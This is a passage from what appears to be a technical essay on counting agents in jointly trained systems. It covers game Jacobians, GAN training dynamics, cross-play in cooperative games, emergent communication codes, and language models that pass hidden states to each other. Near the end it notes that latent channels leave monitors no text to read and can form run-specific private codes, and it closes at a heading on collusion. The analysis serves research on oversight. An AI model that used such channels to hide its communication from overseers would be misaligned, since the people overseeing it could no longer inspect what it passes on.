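J = [[∂²ℓ₁/∂x², ∂²ℓ₁/∂x∂y], [∂²ℓ₂/∂y∂x, ∂²ℓ₂/∂y²]]

The off-diagonal entries measure how each module's gradient changes when the other module's parameters change. If ξ is the gradient of a single function, these entries must match because the order of differentiation makes no difference, so J is symmetric. The converse holds if the parameters can take any real values. A game whose Jacobian is symmetric everywhere is called a potential game, and the single function is its potential.

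Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

J = S + A, with S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and A = ½(J − Jᵀ)

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. In a potential game, A is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues named the opposite case, where S is zero everywhere, a Hamiltonian game, after the equations of frictionless mechanics. Such a game conserves ½‖ξ‖², as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy.

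A nonzero A means that the two modules respond to each other unequally. This can come from conflict, where each module undoes the other's progress, or from one-sided pursuit, where one module adapts to a second that does not adapt to it. The stop-gradient in robot controllers produces one-sided pursuit, because the action expert adapts to the backbone but the backbone does not adapt to the action expert. J is therefore asymmetric, with one off-diagonal block zero and the other nonzero, even though neither module works against the other.

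### Three worked cases

Three games with one parameter per module show what the test can and cannot detect.

| Losses | J | S | A | Training with small simultaneous steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy and xy | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | 0 | Lowers xy at every step |
| xy and −xy | [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] | 0 | [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] | Spirals slowly outward |
| −qa and ½(q − 1 + a)² | [[0, −1], [1, 1]] | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | [[0, −1], [1, 0]] | Spirals in to a = 1, q = 0 |

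The modules in the first game share a loss, which always makes J symmetric. A robot backbone and its action expert also share a loss when they are trained end-to-end on motor errors. A shared loss does not guarantee a good outcome. At x = y = 0, neither module can lower the loss xy by moving alone, so the point is a Nash equilibrium. But after almost any small disturbance, the parameters move away from it and the loss falls without limit.

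The second game changes only one sign, so the first module's loss is now the second module's gain. The vector ξ = (y, −x) is perpendicular to the line from the origin to (x, y), so with infinitely small steps the parameters would circle the origin forever. With steps of size η, each simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + η². For η = 0.1, the distance grows by about half a percent per step and by 64% over a hundred steps. If the modules take turns instead, as they do in a GAN, the path stays on a closed curve but still never reaches the equilibrium.

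The third game is a toy actor-critic system. The actor's only parameter is its action a, which earns a reward of a − a²/2. The reward is highest at a = 1, and its slope is 1 − a. The actor has no access to the reward. The critic's only parameter, q, is an estimate of that slope, and its loss, ½(q − 1 + a)², is zero when the estimate is right. The actor's loss is −qa, so each update raises a when q is positive and lowers it when q is negative. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) develops the established idea of a critic that learns the slope of the value instead of its level.

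Here ξ = (−q, q − 1 + a). The off-diagonal entries of J are −1 and 1, and because they differ, no single loss has ξ as its gradient. But ξ is zero only at a = 1 and q = 0, where the reward is at its maximum, and training converges to that point. Starting from a = q = 0 with a step size of 0.5, the action reaches 1 on the fourth step, overshoots to 1.42 by the sixth, and then oscillates towards 1. The system can therefore be described both as two optimisers with different losses and as having one goal.

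The antisymmetric part is the same as in the second game, apart from the direction of rotation. All the difference comes from the single 1 in S, which represents the pull of the critic's own loss on its estimate towards the truth. This pull acts like friction. An analyst therefore cannot tell from A alone whether two modules are opponents or are jointly increasing a reward.

Freezing the critic removes the friction. If q is fixed at any nonzero value, the actor's loss is a straight line and the action drifts forever in one direction. This agrees with the causal analysis, in which the actor and critic together behaved like a reward-maximiser only while the critic kept learning.

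For small steps, a changes at the rate q, and q changes at the rate (1 − a) − q. A single module trained only on the reward, by gradient ascent with momentum, would follow the same equations. With momentum, the optimiser keeps a running velocity, adds the current slope to it and reduces it by friction. Here the critic's estimate q takes the place of that velocity, so an analyst with only the equations could not tell whether q belongs to a second agent or to the first agent's optimiser.

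### How GANs behaved in training

GANs made these dynamics a practical problem. In the original minimax version, the generator and discriminator have exactly opposite losses, like the modules in the second game. Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless found a single loss in it. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the densities of the real and the generated samples. Putting this into the GAN objective leaves a function of the generator alone:

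C(G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data ‖ p_g)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. So if the discriminator is trained to its optimum before each generator update, the generator simply minimises the distance between its distribution and that of the real data.

The convergence proof needs that condition and also assumes that training adjusts the distribution p_g directly, not the weights of a network. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues took only one discriminator step per generator step. They also warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator that trains too long against an outdated discriminator turns many noise inputs into the same sample. Researchers now usually call this mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster in the data, such as one kind of digit.

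*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) explains why collapse and cycling occur together. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting all its samples on the one point that the discriminator rates as most real. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, the generator moves to another, and the cycle repeats. In the paper's test on eight clusters arranged in a circle, a standard GAN moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time.

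Their remedy was to train the generator against the discriminator's future. The procedure simulates K further discriminator updates and differentiates through them, so the generator's gradient has two terms:

df_K/dθ_G = ∂f/∂θ_G + (∂f/∂θ_D^K) · (dθ_D^K/dθ_G)

Here f is the GAN objective, θ_G are the generator's parameters, and θ_D^K are the discriminator's parameters after the K simulated updates. The second term, which standard training leaves out, measures how a change in the generator would change the discriminator. Running more discriminator steps between generator steps would not add this term. The term vanishes if K is large enough to fully optimise the discriminator, which is the case in the original proof.

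The xy game shows why this helps. If the first module accounts for one future step by the second, its gradient changes from y to y + 2ηx. This adds a positive entry to S. At η = 0.1, the path then shrinks by about half a percent per step instead of growing by about half a percent.

Metz and colleagues counted how many of 1,000 combinations of three handwritten digits a GAN learned to produce.

| Discriminator size relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
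|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Ten steps of unrolling helped with both discriminators, but the larger discriminator made more difference than any amount of unrolling. The apparent drop with one step in the second row is within the standard errors.

The causal test's main theorem also assumes that no agent exploits its influence on how another agent adapts, but an unrolled generator is designed to exploit that influence.

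Until 2019 it was unclear whether GANs trained on real images rotate as the small examples do. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) found significant rotation in several kinds of GAN, including ones trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. They examined the eigenvalues of J near the points where training settled. Complex eigenvalues mean that training rotates around such a point instead of approaching it directly, as it does when the eigenvalues are real. If the modules shared one loss, J would be symmetric and all its eigenvalues would be real.

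Berard and colleagues also found that good GANs often settle where the generator's loss is at a saddle point. The generator could lower its loss by changing if the discriminator stayed fixed, but the discriminator's reaction cancels the gain. They compare this to a ball that stays on a saddle because the saddle is rotating. Neither module's loss alone would explain why training stops there. The toy actor-critic is a milder case, since its actor's loss has no minimum when q is frozen at a nonzero value.

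These results are old, but *One Pass Is Not Enough*, a May 2026 paper on image generators, still calls mode collapse "the central concern with adversarial training".

### GANs as actor-critic systems

Pfau and Vinyals describe a reinforcement learning problem in which a GAN is almost an actor-critic system. The actor's action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly shows either that image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 for a real image and 0 for a generated one. The critic, which predicts the reward from the image, corresponds to the discriminator, and the actor, which is trained with the critic's gradient, corresponds to the generator.

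For the match to hold, the actor must not see the environment's state, because otherwise it could pass on the real image. The critic must use the discriminator's cross-entropy loss instead of squared error, and the actor must skip its update whenever the environment shows a real image.

The correspondence does not extend to the reward. The actor's image has no influence on whether the environment shows a real one, so every policy earns 0.5 on average and the true policy gradient is zero. The critic cannot learn from examples that every policy earns the same. It learns which features go with reward, and the actor changes its images to include them. The new images still earn nothing, so the critic lowers its estimate for them and the cycle repeats. Pfau and Vinyals conclude that the modules become adversaries because the actor has no causal effect on the reward, even though they are wired like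 a cooperative pair.

This distinction affects how many agents to count. An ordinary actor and critic can be described as one agent that maximises reward, but the same description of a GAN predicts nothing, because every image the generator could produce earns the same reward. A GAN can instead be described as one optimiser that minimises C(G), but this is a different goal, and the description holds only while the discriminator stays close to optimal for the current generator. An architecture diagram would not show these differences, so the analyst has to know whether the first module's output can change the quantity that the second module predicts.

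### What an asymmetric Jacobian leaves open

Even a single policy's update can have an asymmetric Jacobian, so asymmetry does not show that there are several agents. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) examined the common practice of dropping one of the policy gradient's discount factors, which make later rewards count for less. In their example, one policy makes decisions in two states and has one parameter for each. The off-diagonal entries of the resulting update's Jacobian differ by an amount proportional to 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so the update is not the gradient of any function when γ is below 1.

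In another of their examples, the same kind of update drives a policy towards the worst possible behaviour, with or without discounting. So one module with one reward can fail the test and end up at the minimum, although the toy actor and critic also fail it and reach the maximum.

A critic alone can also fail the test. Temporal-difference learning, the standard way to train a critic, adjusts each prediction towards the next reward plus the next prediction. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) explains that this adjustment is an exact gradient if the sequence of states is reversible, meaning that it is statistically the same when run backwards. In general, the adjustment is something weaker, which the paper calls a splitting of a gradient.

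Conversely, a symmetric Jacobian does not show that the modules have a common interest. Letcher and colleagues give the losses x² + y² for a module that controls x and −(x² + y²) for a module that controls y, which are exact opposites. Each module's gradient depends only on its own parameter, so neither module can affect the other's updates. J is therefore symmetric, and training descends the single function x² − y².

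#### Dependence on coordinates

Letcher and colleagues note that rotating the parameter space preserves the split into S and A, but other changes of coordinates do not. Even a change of learning rate can alter the split. Suppose the losses are xy and 2xy. Both modules reduce xy, but J is [[0, 1], [2, 0]], which is asymmetric. Measuring y in units of √2 makes it symmetric again. This matters in practice because Adam, the optimiser in most of the GAN experiments above, constantly rescales each parameter's steps.

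In the toy actor-critic, if the critic learns more than four times as fast as the actor, the eigenvalues of J become real and the rotation stops. A change of coordinates that mixes a and q then turns the whole system into plain gradient descent on one function. With equal learning rates, the eigenvalues are complex, and no fixed linear change of coordinates can do this.

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, make the objection more general. They prove that if some quantity falls throughout training, one can write the updates as the negative gradient of that quantity multiplied by a positive definite matrix. This is natural gradient descent, which is steepest descent with a different measure of distance that may change from point to point. By this standard, the toy system's actor and critic minimise one loss even with equal learning rates, because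 in the limit of small steps the quantity (a − 1)² + (a − 1)q + q² falls at every moment until training ends.

The objection is sound, but some distinctions remain. In the game with losses xy and −xy, small steps bring the parameters back to where they started, so no quantity can keep falling. Checking whether any quantity falls throughout training is therefore a more robust test than checking whether J is symmetric. It is also less informative, because the quantity may not be one the designers care about. In the toy system, the reward declines for a while after the action overshoots.

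The same network can even be described either as minimising one loss or as playing a game. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh, 2026) takes an ordinary network with one loss and treats its lower layers as a leader and its final layer as a follower. The follower adapts fully to whatever the leader does, and the leader's loss takes this into account. The paper proves that training the final layer faster than the rest solves this game, which has the same best solutions as the original problem. Although ordinary networks can be described as two-player games in this way, few people would conclude that they all contain two agents.

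#### No general split into two games

The split J = S + A applies to the matrix J at each point, and the pieces at different points need not together define two games. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that, as a result, not every game is a cooperative game plus a conflict.

A game can be the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game only if A, the antisymmetric part of its Jacobian, is the same at every point. The potential game contributes nothing to A because its Jacobian is symmetric. The Hamiltonian game's Jacobian is antisymmetric everywhere, so the second derivatives of its vector field must all be zero and the Jacobian must be constant. In Nota and Thomas's two-state example, A varies with the parameters, so no such split exists.

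Zhou and colleagues offer two other decompositions. One has an exact potential part and an approximate remainder, and the other has an approximate potential part and an exact remainder. The analyst's choice of inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles between games, determines which one results. A figure such as "70% cooperative" would therefore depend on a convention.

Games with a finite number of actions are easier to analyse. *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) builds on an older result that any such game is the sum of a potential game and a "harmonic" one, in which the incentives to move towards and away from each outcome cancel. Legacci and colleagues show that under a standard learning rule, play in the harmonic part keeps returning close to where it began. But they had to replace ordinary distance with a special geometry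 to make the decomposition match the learning dynamics. Neural networks have continuous parameters, so the finite result does not carry over to them directly.

### Measurements in language models

Nobody seems to have published S and A for a pair of jointly trained language models. The full Jacobian of a model with a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries, but an analyst would not need all of them. The analyst could multiply J by a random vector from the left and from the right, and the average squared difference between the two results equals the squared size of J − Jᵀ. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses this estimate to check whether the outputs of image-generating networks form a gradient. Modules that exchange text would probably be harder to measure, because the analyst would also have to estimate how a change in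 one module alters the text the other receives.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (October 2026) comes closest to measuring an entry of J. It studies a language model, the actor, that learns from gradients passed through a critic. On an arithmetic puzzle, the researchers refitted the critic's output layer twenty times, replacing 5% of its data each time, and compared the actor's gradient before and after. The cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.98 for one type of critic and 0.99 for another. The direction of the actor's gradient thus hardly changed when the critic did, and over that stretch of training the critic acted much like a fixed loss. The experiment does not show how the critic responds to the actor, which is the other half of the interaction.

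Most other studies compare the gradients of two roles within one model. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) measures the gradients for interpreting and for generating images in Janus-Pro-7B, a model that does both, and reports a mean cosine between them of −0.0001 over 200 batches. The cosines between gradients from batches of the same task were slightly higher, at 0.04 and 0.006. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) also finds nearly perpendicular gradients for reasoning and for tool use, and recommends giving each its own parameters.

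This does not show that the roles are separate agents. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that common reinforcement learning methods produce near-zero cosines by themselves, because the advantages within a group of answers sum to zero, which cancels the direction that all tasks share. The cosine also measures something different from J. Modules with separate parameters always have perpendicular updates, whether they share the loss xy or play xy against −xy. The two cases differ in how each module's gradient changes when the other module moves.

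A single loss in the training code is not good evidence that the modules minimise one loss, either. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model plays both a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which responds to them. The code adds the two roles' losses and differentiates the sum. But as in other policy-gradient methods, it treats the advantages as constants when differentiating, then recomputes them from the roles' current behaviour at every step. The sum is therefore a different function at each step, and the updates are not guaranteed to descend any fixed function. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a similar pair, a Proposer and a Solver, as optimising different objectives although one procedure updates both.

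Direct evidence of GAN-like cycling in language models is thin. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) says that earlier attempts to train interacting language models often became unstable or collapsed, and reports more than 250 steps of steady improvement for its own three-role system. *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no obvious mode collapse when it trained a text generator against a discriminator. It infers this from the discriminator's accuracy, which kept dropping after each generator update, whereas repetitive text should have been easy to detect. But a generator that moved from one narrow pattern to the next might produce the same drops, so they do not rule out cycling.

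Developers still take precautions. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a language model against a discriminator made from the same underlying model. The paper trains the discriminator on a mixture of recent and older samples to prevent cycling and forgetting, and updates it only when its accuracy falls below a threshold. Pfau and Vinyals listed both ideas ten years earlier, although their attempt to train a GAN with a store of old samples failed even on simple distributions.

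The theory has a similar gap. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that a form of language-model self-play converges on average over the course of training, but leaves open whether the final model does. In a game where one player's objective is xy and the other's is −xy, the parameters circle the equilibrium when the steps are very small. Their average position over a full circle is exactly the equilibrium, but they never reach it. Developers deploy a final model, so a guarantee about the average does not show how that model will behave.

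## Modules that work only with the partners they were trained with

The causal test and the loss test are both about how modules adapt. A third test is about what information each module has, and whether a module from another training run could replace it.

### When a team reduces to one decision-maker

The standard model of a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Several agents act in one environment and share one reward, but each has its own observations. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added explicit messages to this model. They proved that if communication is free and complete, the team's problem is the same as that of a single agent that receives everyone's observations and chooses everyone's actions.

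The proof starts by showing that no way of communicating does better than reporting everything. If another scheme, in which members sometimes stayed silent or even lied, earned reward K, members who had everyone's observations could work out which messages it would have produced and act as they would have under it, so they would also earn K. Under full reporting, all members have the same history, and one policy over that history can specify what each of them does.

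The result requires all members to have exactly the same reward and to share one correct model of the environment, and each must know that the others share it. Sending messages must not reduce the reward. Messages must arrive immediately and without error, and they must be able to carry a complete observation. Every member must remember everything it has observed or received.

Without free communication, deciding whether a team of two or more can reach a given reward is NEXP-complete, a class of problems for which all known methods take exponential time or longer. Free communication makes the problem PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single agent with incomplete observations. Communication doesn't change the difficulty if every member observes the whole state or if no member observes anything. In both cases the members have no private information to exchange, so in this model private information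 is what makes them separate agents.

This gives a condition for treating the human and the robot in the assistance game as one agent, as Kenton and colleagues' algorithm wrongly did. An analyst would lose nothing by merging them if the human could convey their preferences completely and without effort, but real people can't.

An analyst cannot tell which information is private to one agent by looking only at the message channel. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained pairs of simulated robots in which only one robot could observe the target. When two humanoids carried an object by fixed handles, pairs with no message channel succeeded 99.9% of the time, because each robot could sense through the handles where the other was heading. When an aerial robot had to direct a ground vehicle that it could not touch, pairs with a two-bit channel succeeded 98% of the time, compared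 with 24% for the best hand-written controller without a channel.

The theorem describes the best policies a team could have, but training may not find them. In the coordination game from Jørgensen and colleagues, the two players share a utility function and have nothing to hide from each other, but they can still settle on the worse outcome. The theorem also assumes that the team members follow one agreed joint policy. Joint training can produce that agreement, but players trained in separate runs lack it.

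### Partners from separate runs

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Players trained together settle on one of the nine and get 1. Players from different training runs usually choose different levers, so when they are paired their expected reward is 1/9, about 0.11. They would have gotten 0.9 if both had learned to choose the tenth lever.

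Pairing players from separate runs is called cross-play. Write J(A, B) for the expected score with A in the first seat and B in the second. For runs 1 and 2, the cross-play score is

XP = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(A₂, B₁)]

and the usual measure of incompatibility is the average score with training partners minus the average cross-play score.

Hu and colleagues measured this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They can give hints about colour or rank, but hints are limited, so experienced players also rely on conventions about what a hint or a move implies. The researchers trained twelve models with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network architecture. The base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was the strongest method for Hanabi at the time.

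| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so an ordinary evaluation would not have shown the difference. The SAD players failed with partners they had not trained with because their conventions clashed. One used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

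Other-play discourages such conventions by giving each player a random relabelling of the colours during training. A convention tied to one colour then fails, because the partner sees that colour under another name. Other-play maximises the expected score J(π¹, φ(π²)), averaged over the game's symmetries φ, where π¹ and π² are the two players' policies. Some conventions still survive. For example, one player learned to use a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The extra task of predicting whether a card is playable helped even more than other-play did on its own.

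A different training rule nearly closes the gap between players' scores with their training partners and with others. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains each player to interpret its partners' moves as if a random player had made them, so a move conveys nothing by convention. In three-player Hanabi, these players scored 20.52 with their training partners and 20.41 with others. Players trained with other-play scored 23.98 and 17.36, so off-belief players did about 3.5 points worse with their training partners. The cards are equally private in both cases, so low scores with new partners come from the training method as well as from the game.

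Cross-play scores also depend on who the other partners are. Hu and colleagues asked twenty members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. The members averaged 15.75 with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a published self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its success with such similar partners did not carry over to people.

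More recent evidence suggests that small engineering differences matter less. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents for Yokai, another cooperative game, and varied details of the code such as weight initialisation and the learning-rate schedule. Eleven versions played well enough to include. Agents averaged 4.89 when paired with agents from separate runs of the same version, and 4.85 when paired with agents from different versions. But all the versions used other-play, which is designed to produce compatible partners, so the result may not hold for ordinary joint training.

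### What low cross-play implies for the count

A low score with other partners means that the modules' skill depends on the partners they were trained with. The 23.97 that SAD players score together is weak evidence of what either would score with a different partner. An analyst who plans to replace one module, update it separately or test it with a stand-in partner needs to evaluate the new combination. *Discovering Temporal Structure* defines modularity as the ability to reuse the solution to a subtask without concern for how it was solved, and these players lack it.

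A group whose members work only with their training partners is not necessarily one agent. Hanabi players cannot see their own cards, and each hint uses a turn and one of a limited number of tokens, so Pynadath and Tambe's reduction does not apply to them. They are separate decision-makers with a common reward and private conventions. Under the loss test, they would nevertheless count as one optimiser because they share a reward. Low cross-play scores don't show a conflict of goals either, since every run trained on the same reward.

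High cross-play is equally poor evidence that modules are separate agents. In the earlier actor-critic example, accurate critics from different runs would all make the same predictions, and an actor from any run would respond to them with the same choice. If the actor and critic share no layers, they can be swapped between runs, yet in the causal abstraction the pair is one agent that maximises reward.

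Cross-play gives a low score even to parts that hardly anyone would call agents. If someone joins the lower layers of an ordinary neural network to the upper layers of a network from another training run, the combination will usually fail, because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary and differs between runs. So cross-play is a good test of whether an analyst can evaluate or replace modules one at a time, but not of how many agents there are.

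### How a private code forms

Suppose one module knows which of four rooms contains a goal and can send one of four symbols to a module that has to go there. There are 24 ways to match symbols to rooms, and all of them earn the same reward, so the reward does not determine which code the modules learn. If each run settles on one at random, a receiver paired with a sender from another run will go to the right room only a quarter of the time on average.

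*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways for agents to learn a code. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), the sender learns which messages to send by trial and error, as it does with any other action. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the receiver's error passes back to the sender through the message.

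| Step | RIAL | DIAL |
|---|---|---|
| The sender produces a message | It picks the symbol with the highest estimated value, and sometimes a random one | It outputs a real number, m |
| The message travels | As a discrete symbol | As a number between 0 and 1, after the addition of noise |
| The receiver acts and learns | It reduces the error in its estimate of its action's value | The same |
| The sender learns what to send | From the team reward that follows | From the derivative of the receiver's error with respect to m |
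| After training | No change | The message is 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise |

RIAL uses data coupling, since only values pass between the modules. DIAL uses end-to-end coupling during training and data coupling afterwards. The noise added to DIAL's messages during training pushes them towards the two ends of their range, so little information is lost when they are reduced to single bits.

Foerster and colleagues explain the advantage of DIAL with a small game. The sender observes a bit s₁, and the receiver observes a bit s₂ and chooses a binary action a. The reward is r = (−1)^(s₁+s₂+a), which is 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. While the receiver ignores the messages, the average reward is zero for every message, so RIAL's sender has nothing to learn from.

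DIAL's sender does, because random initial weights will almost always make the receiver's estimate Q depend slightly on the message. Suppose the dependence is ∂Q/∂m = k(−1)^(s₂+a), with a small k, and that Q itself is still close to zero. Reducing the receiver's error then moves the message in the direction

r · ∂Q/∂m = (−1)^(s₁+s₂+a) · k(−1)^(s₂+a) = k(−1)^(s₁)

The receiver's bit and action cancel. If k is positive, m rises when s₁ is 0 and falls when s₁ is 1, so the message begins to reveal the sender's bit. If k is negative, the opposite code develops. The code depends on which sign the receiver's initial weights happen to give k, and a receiver whose weights gave k the other sign would misread it.

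In one experiment, prisoners enter a room one at a time in random order and can leave a light switch on or off. One of them must announce when everyone has visited, and a premature announcement fails. With three prisoners, both methods, DIAL and RIAL, found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, DIAL did best when the prisoners shared one network, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than players that could not communicate. In another task, two players each saw a handwritten digit and had to identify the other's digit from four one-bit messages. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, and RIAL failed to learn the task.

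Later results have been less favourable to DIAL. Chauhan and Bera compared RIAL with a version of DIAL that sends one of four symbols. In their task, two robot arms move one object, and only one arm has information about the target. RIAL succeeded 69% of the time and the DIAL version 56%, against 49% with no messages. A hand-written code with the same four symbols reached 94%, so four symbols could carry enough information. The DIAL version reached 86% when it started with a receiver that already responded to the hand-written code. That run also inherited trained movements and had twice as much total training, but the result suggests that the main obstacle is finding a code before the receiver has learned to use one.

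Chauhan and Bera also tested how well the codes worked with partners from other runs. In the task with the aerial robot and the ground vehicle, agents from 25 runs averaged 98% success with their own partners and 14% with those from other runs, which is worse than the 24% of the controller without messages. If the codes differed only in their labels, translating symbols between runs would close the gap. The best relabelling closed about 17% of it, and a scrambled one closed 9%. The messages combined information about the goal's location with the direction the vehicle should steer, so a symbol may have no fixed translation. A separate translation for each of the four types of situation did not help, but two of the types had almost no data.

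Developers can at least postpone the choice of a communication code. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a maze where messages work only from certain phone booths. The agents first learned to find the booths through off-belief learning, which gives them no preference among messages, and then used DIAL to develop a code. Lo and colleagues expect agents from the first stage to work better with partners they weren't trained with, but did not test this.

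### Goals with a fixed meaning

In the FeUdal design, the Manager's message to the Worker is a goal, and Vezhnevets and colleagues block the gradient that DIAL would let through. They fix the goal's meaning with the Manager's update rule:

∇g = A · ∇cos(s_{t+10} − s_t, g)

Here g is the goal, s_t is the Manager's internal description of the state at time t, and A is the Manager's advantage. If the last ten steps went well, the goal turns towards the direction the state moved. The goal therefore always represents a direction of movement, however the Worker uses it. The Worker's gradients train its own network, including a linear map through which the goals influence its actions, but they do not change the goals. The map has no constant term, so the Worker cannot learn to ignore the goals by replacing them with a fixed vector.

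Vezhnevets and colleagues distrusted end-to-end training because, in earlier hierarchical systems, it tended to destroy the division of labour. Either one sub-policy learned to do the whole task, or the upper level switched sub-policies at every step and so controlled each action itself.

"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" reports Atari tests of a version that had the same architecture but let the Worker's gradients train the Manager's goals. This version scored much lower than the full design, but it also lacked the Worker's bonus for following goals, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the gradient from that of the bonus. A Worker trained only on the bonus, without the game's reward, did better than the other altered versions but worse than the full design.

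The ablation's scores are only indirect evidence about what the goals mean. Inspecting the full system gives better evidence. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, the goals in the first room pointed to useful places such as a ladder and a key. In *Seaquest*, the researchers held a single goal constant for a whole episode, and one such goal made the submarine swim up for air. The claim that end-to-end training would have removed this meaning still rests mainly on argument.

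Although the goals have a fixed meaning, a Worker from another run probably couldn't follow them, because they are directions in a state space that each Manager learns for itself. The stopped gradient lets an analyst interpret the goals within one system, but it probably doesn't produce a module that works in other systems.

### Language models that exchange activations

Language models that communicate in text start with a shared code, because they learned it from human writing. Recent systems replace the text with latent communication, which the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) defines as passing a model's internal representations directly into another model's computation. The message can be an input embedding, a hidden state or the cache of intermediate results that attention layers look up. This saves time and avoids losing information when choosing words, but a monitor has no text to read.

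Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, trained such a channel end to end. A planner, a critic and a solver, each a different language model, pass hidden states around a loop, and only the solver writes text, at the end of the last round. The models stay frozen. Small trained links convert one model's hidden state h into the next model's input:

R(h) = W₃h + W₂σ(W₁h)

The W's are matrices of learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. One loss on the final answer trains all the links between models, with gradients passing back through every round. Zou and colleagues prove that connecting the models through text would nearly block these gradients when the models are confident about their next token, because a small change in the hidden state then hardly changes the output. Their links keep the gradients close to full strength.

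On problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, with ten attempts per problem, the larger version solved 86.7% after three rounds. The same arrangement with text messages solved 73.3%. The loss depends only on the final answer, so the critic's hidden states need not contain criticism. This is close to the design that Vezhnevets and colleagues warned against. An earlier training stage provides a partial safeguard by pulling each model's internal states towards the embeddings of correct answers in text.

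The case for counting this system as one agent during training is stronger than for most language-model systems. A single loss shapes all the links between the models, and the models pass on their internal states rather than selected conclusions. The models do not adapt, so under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the candidate for agency is the whole system together with the process that trains its links.

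Researchers can test what such messages convey without translating them. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) connected frozen models that write text by repeatedly revising a draft. Each message consists of four vectors of 128 numbers. For science questions that depend on two facts, they gave each model one fact and varied the message the answering model received.

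| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| From the same question, exchanged four times | 80.8% |
| From a different question, exchanged four times | 46.8% |
| From the same question, exchanged once before answering | 87.8% |

The wrong message did more harm than no message, so the receiver was using the content and not just benefiting from extra computation. In another task, one model had a table of ten codes and the other had the number of the code to look up. A two-way exchange gave 100% accuracy, the same as a single decision-maker with both pieces would achieve. A single message at the end gave 10.8%, about chance, because the model with the table had never received the request. Pynadath and Tambe's assumption that messages arrive immediately therefore matters in practice.

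Gazzaev and colleagues trained channels that were specific to their tasks, and first attempts to reuse them on other tasks brought no detectable benefit. Other trained channels are specific to a pair of models. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) notes that existing methods for passing caches between different models need a separate adapter for each pair. Ten models could need 90 adapters if each direction needs its own.

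However, models that were never trained together can also use unreadable messages. *Think Before You Speak* transfers caches between models of different sizes without training, by blending the sender's cache with the receiver's own, and raises accuracy by up to 8.6 percentage points. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also requires no training. It calculates a rotation that aligns the sender's hidden states with the receiver's inputs, and got the best or joint-best score on 22 of 26 combinations of model and task. Since these models had never adapted to one another, whatever they have in common must come from their separate training, presumably on similar text.

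An analyst therefore has to ask separately whether people can read a channel and whether it works only for the modules that trained with it. Swapping links between separate training runs of Zou and colleagues' system would help answer the second question. A large drop in accuracy would mean that training had created a code specific to each run, on top of whatever the frozen models already shared.

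## What collusion means when modules are trained together

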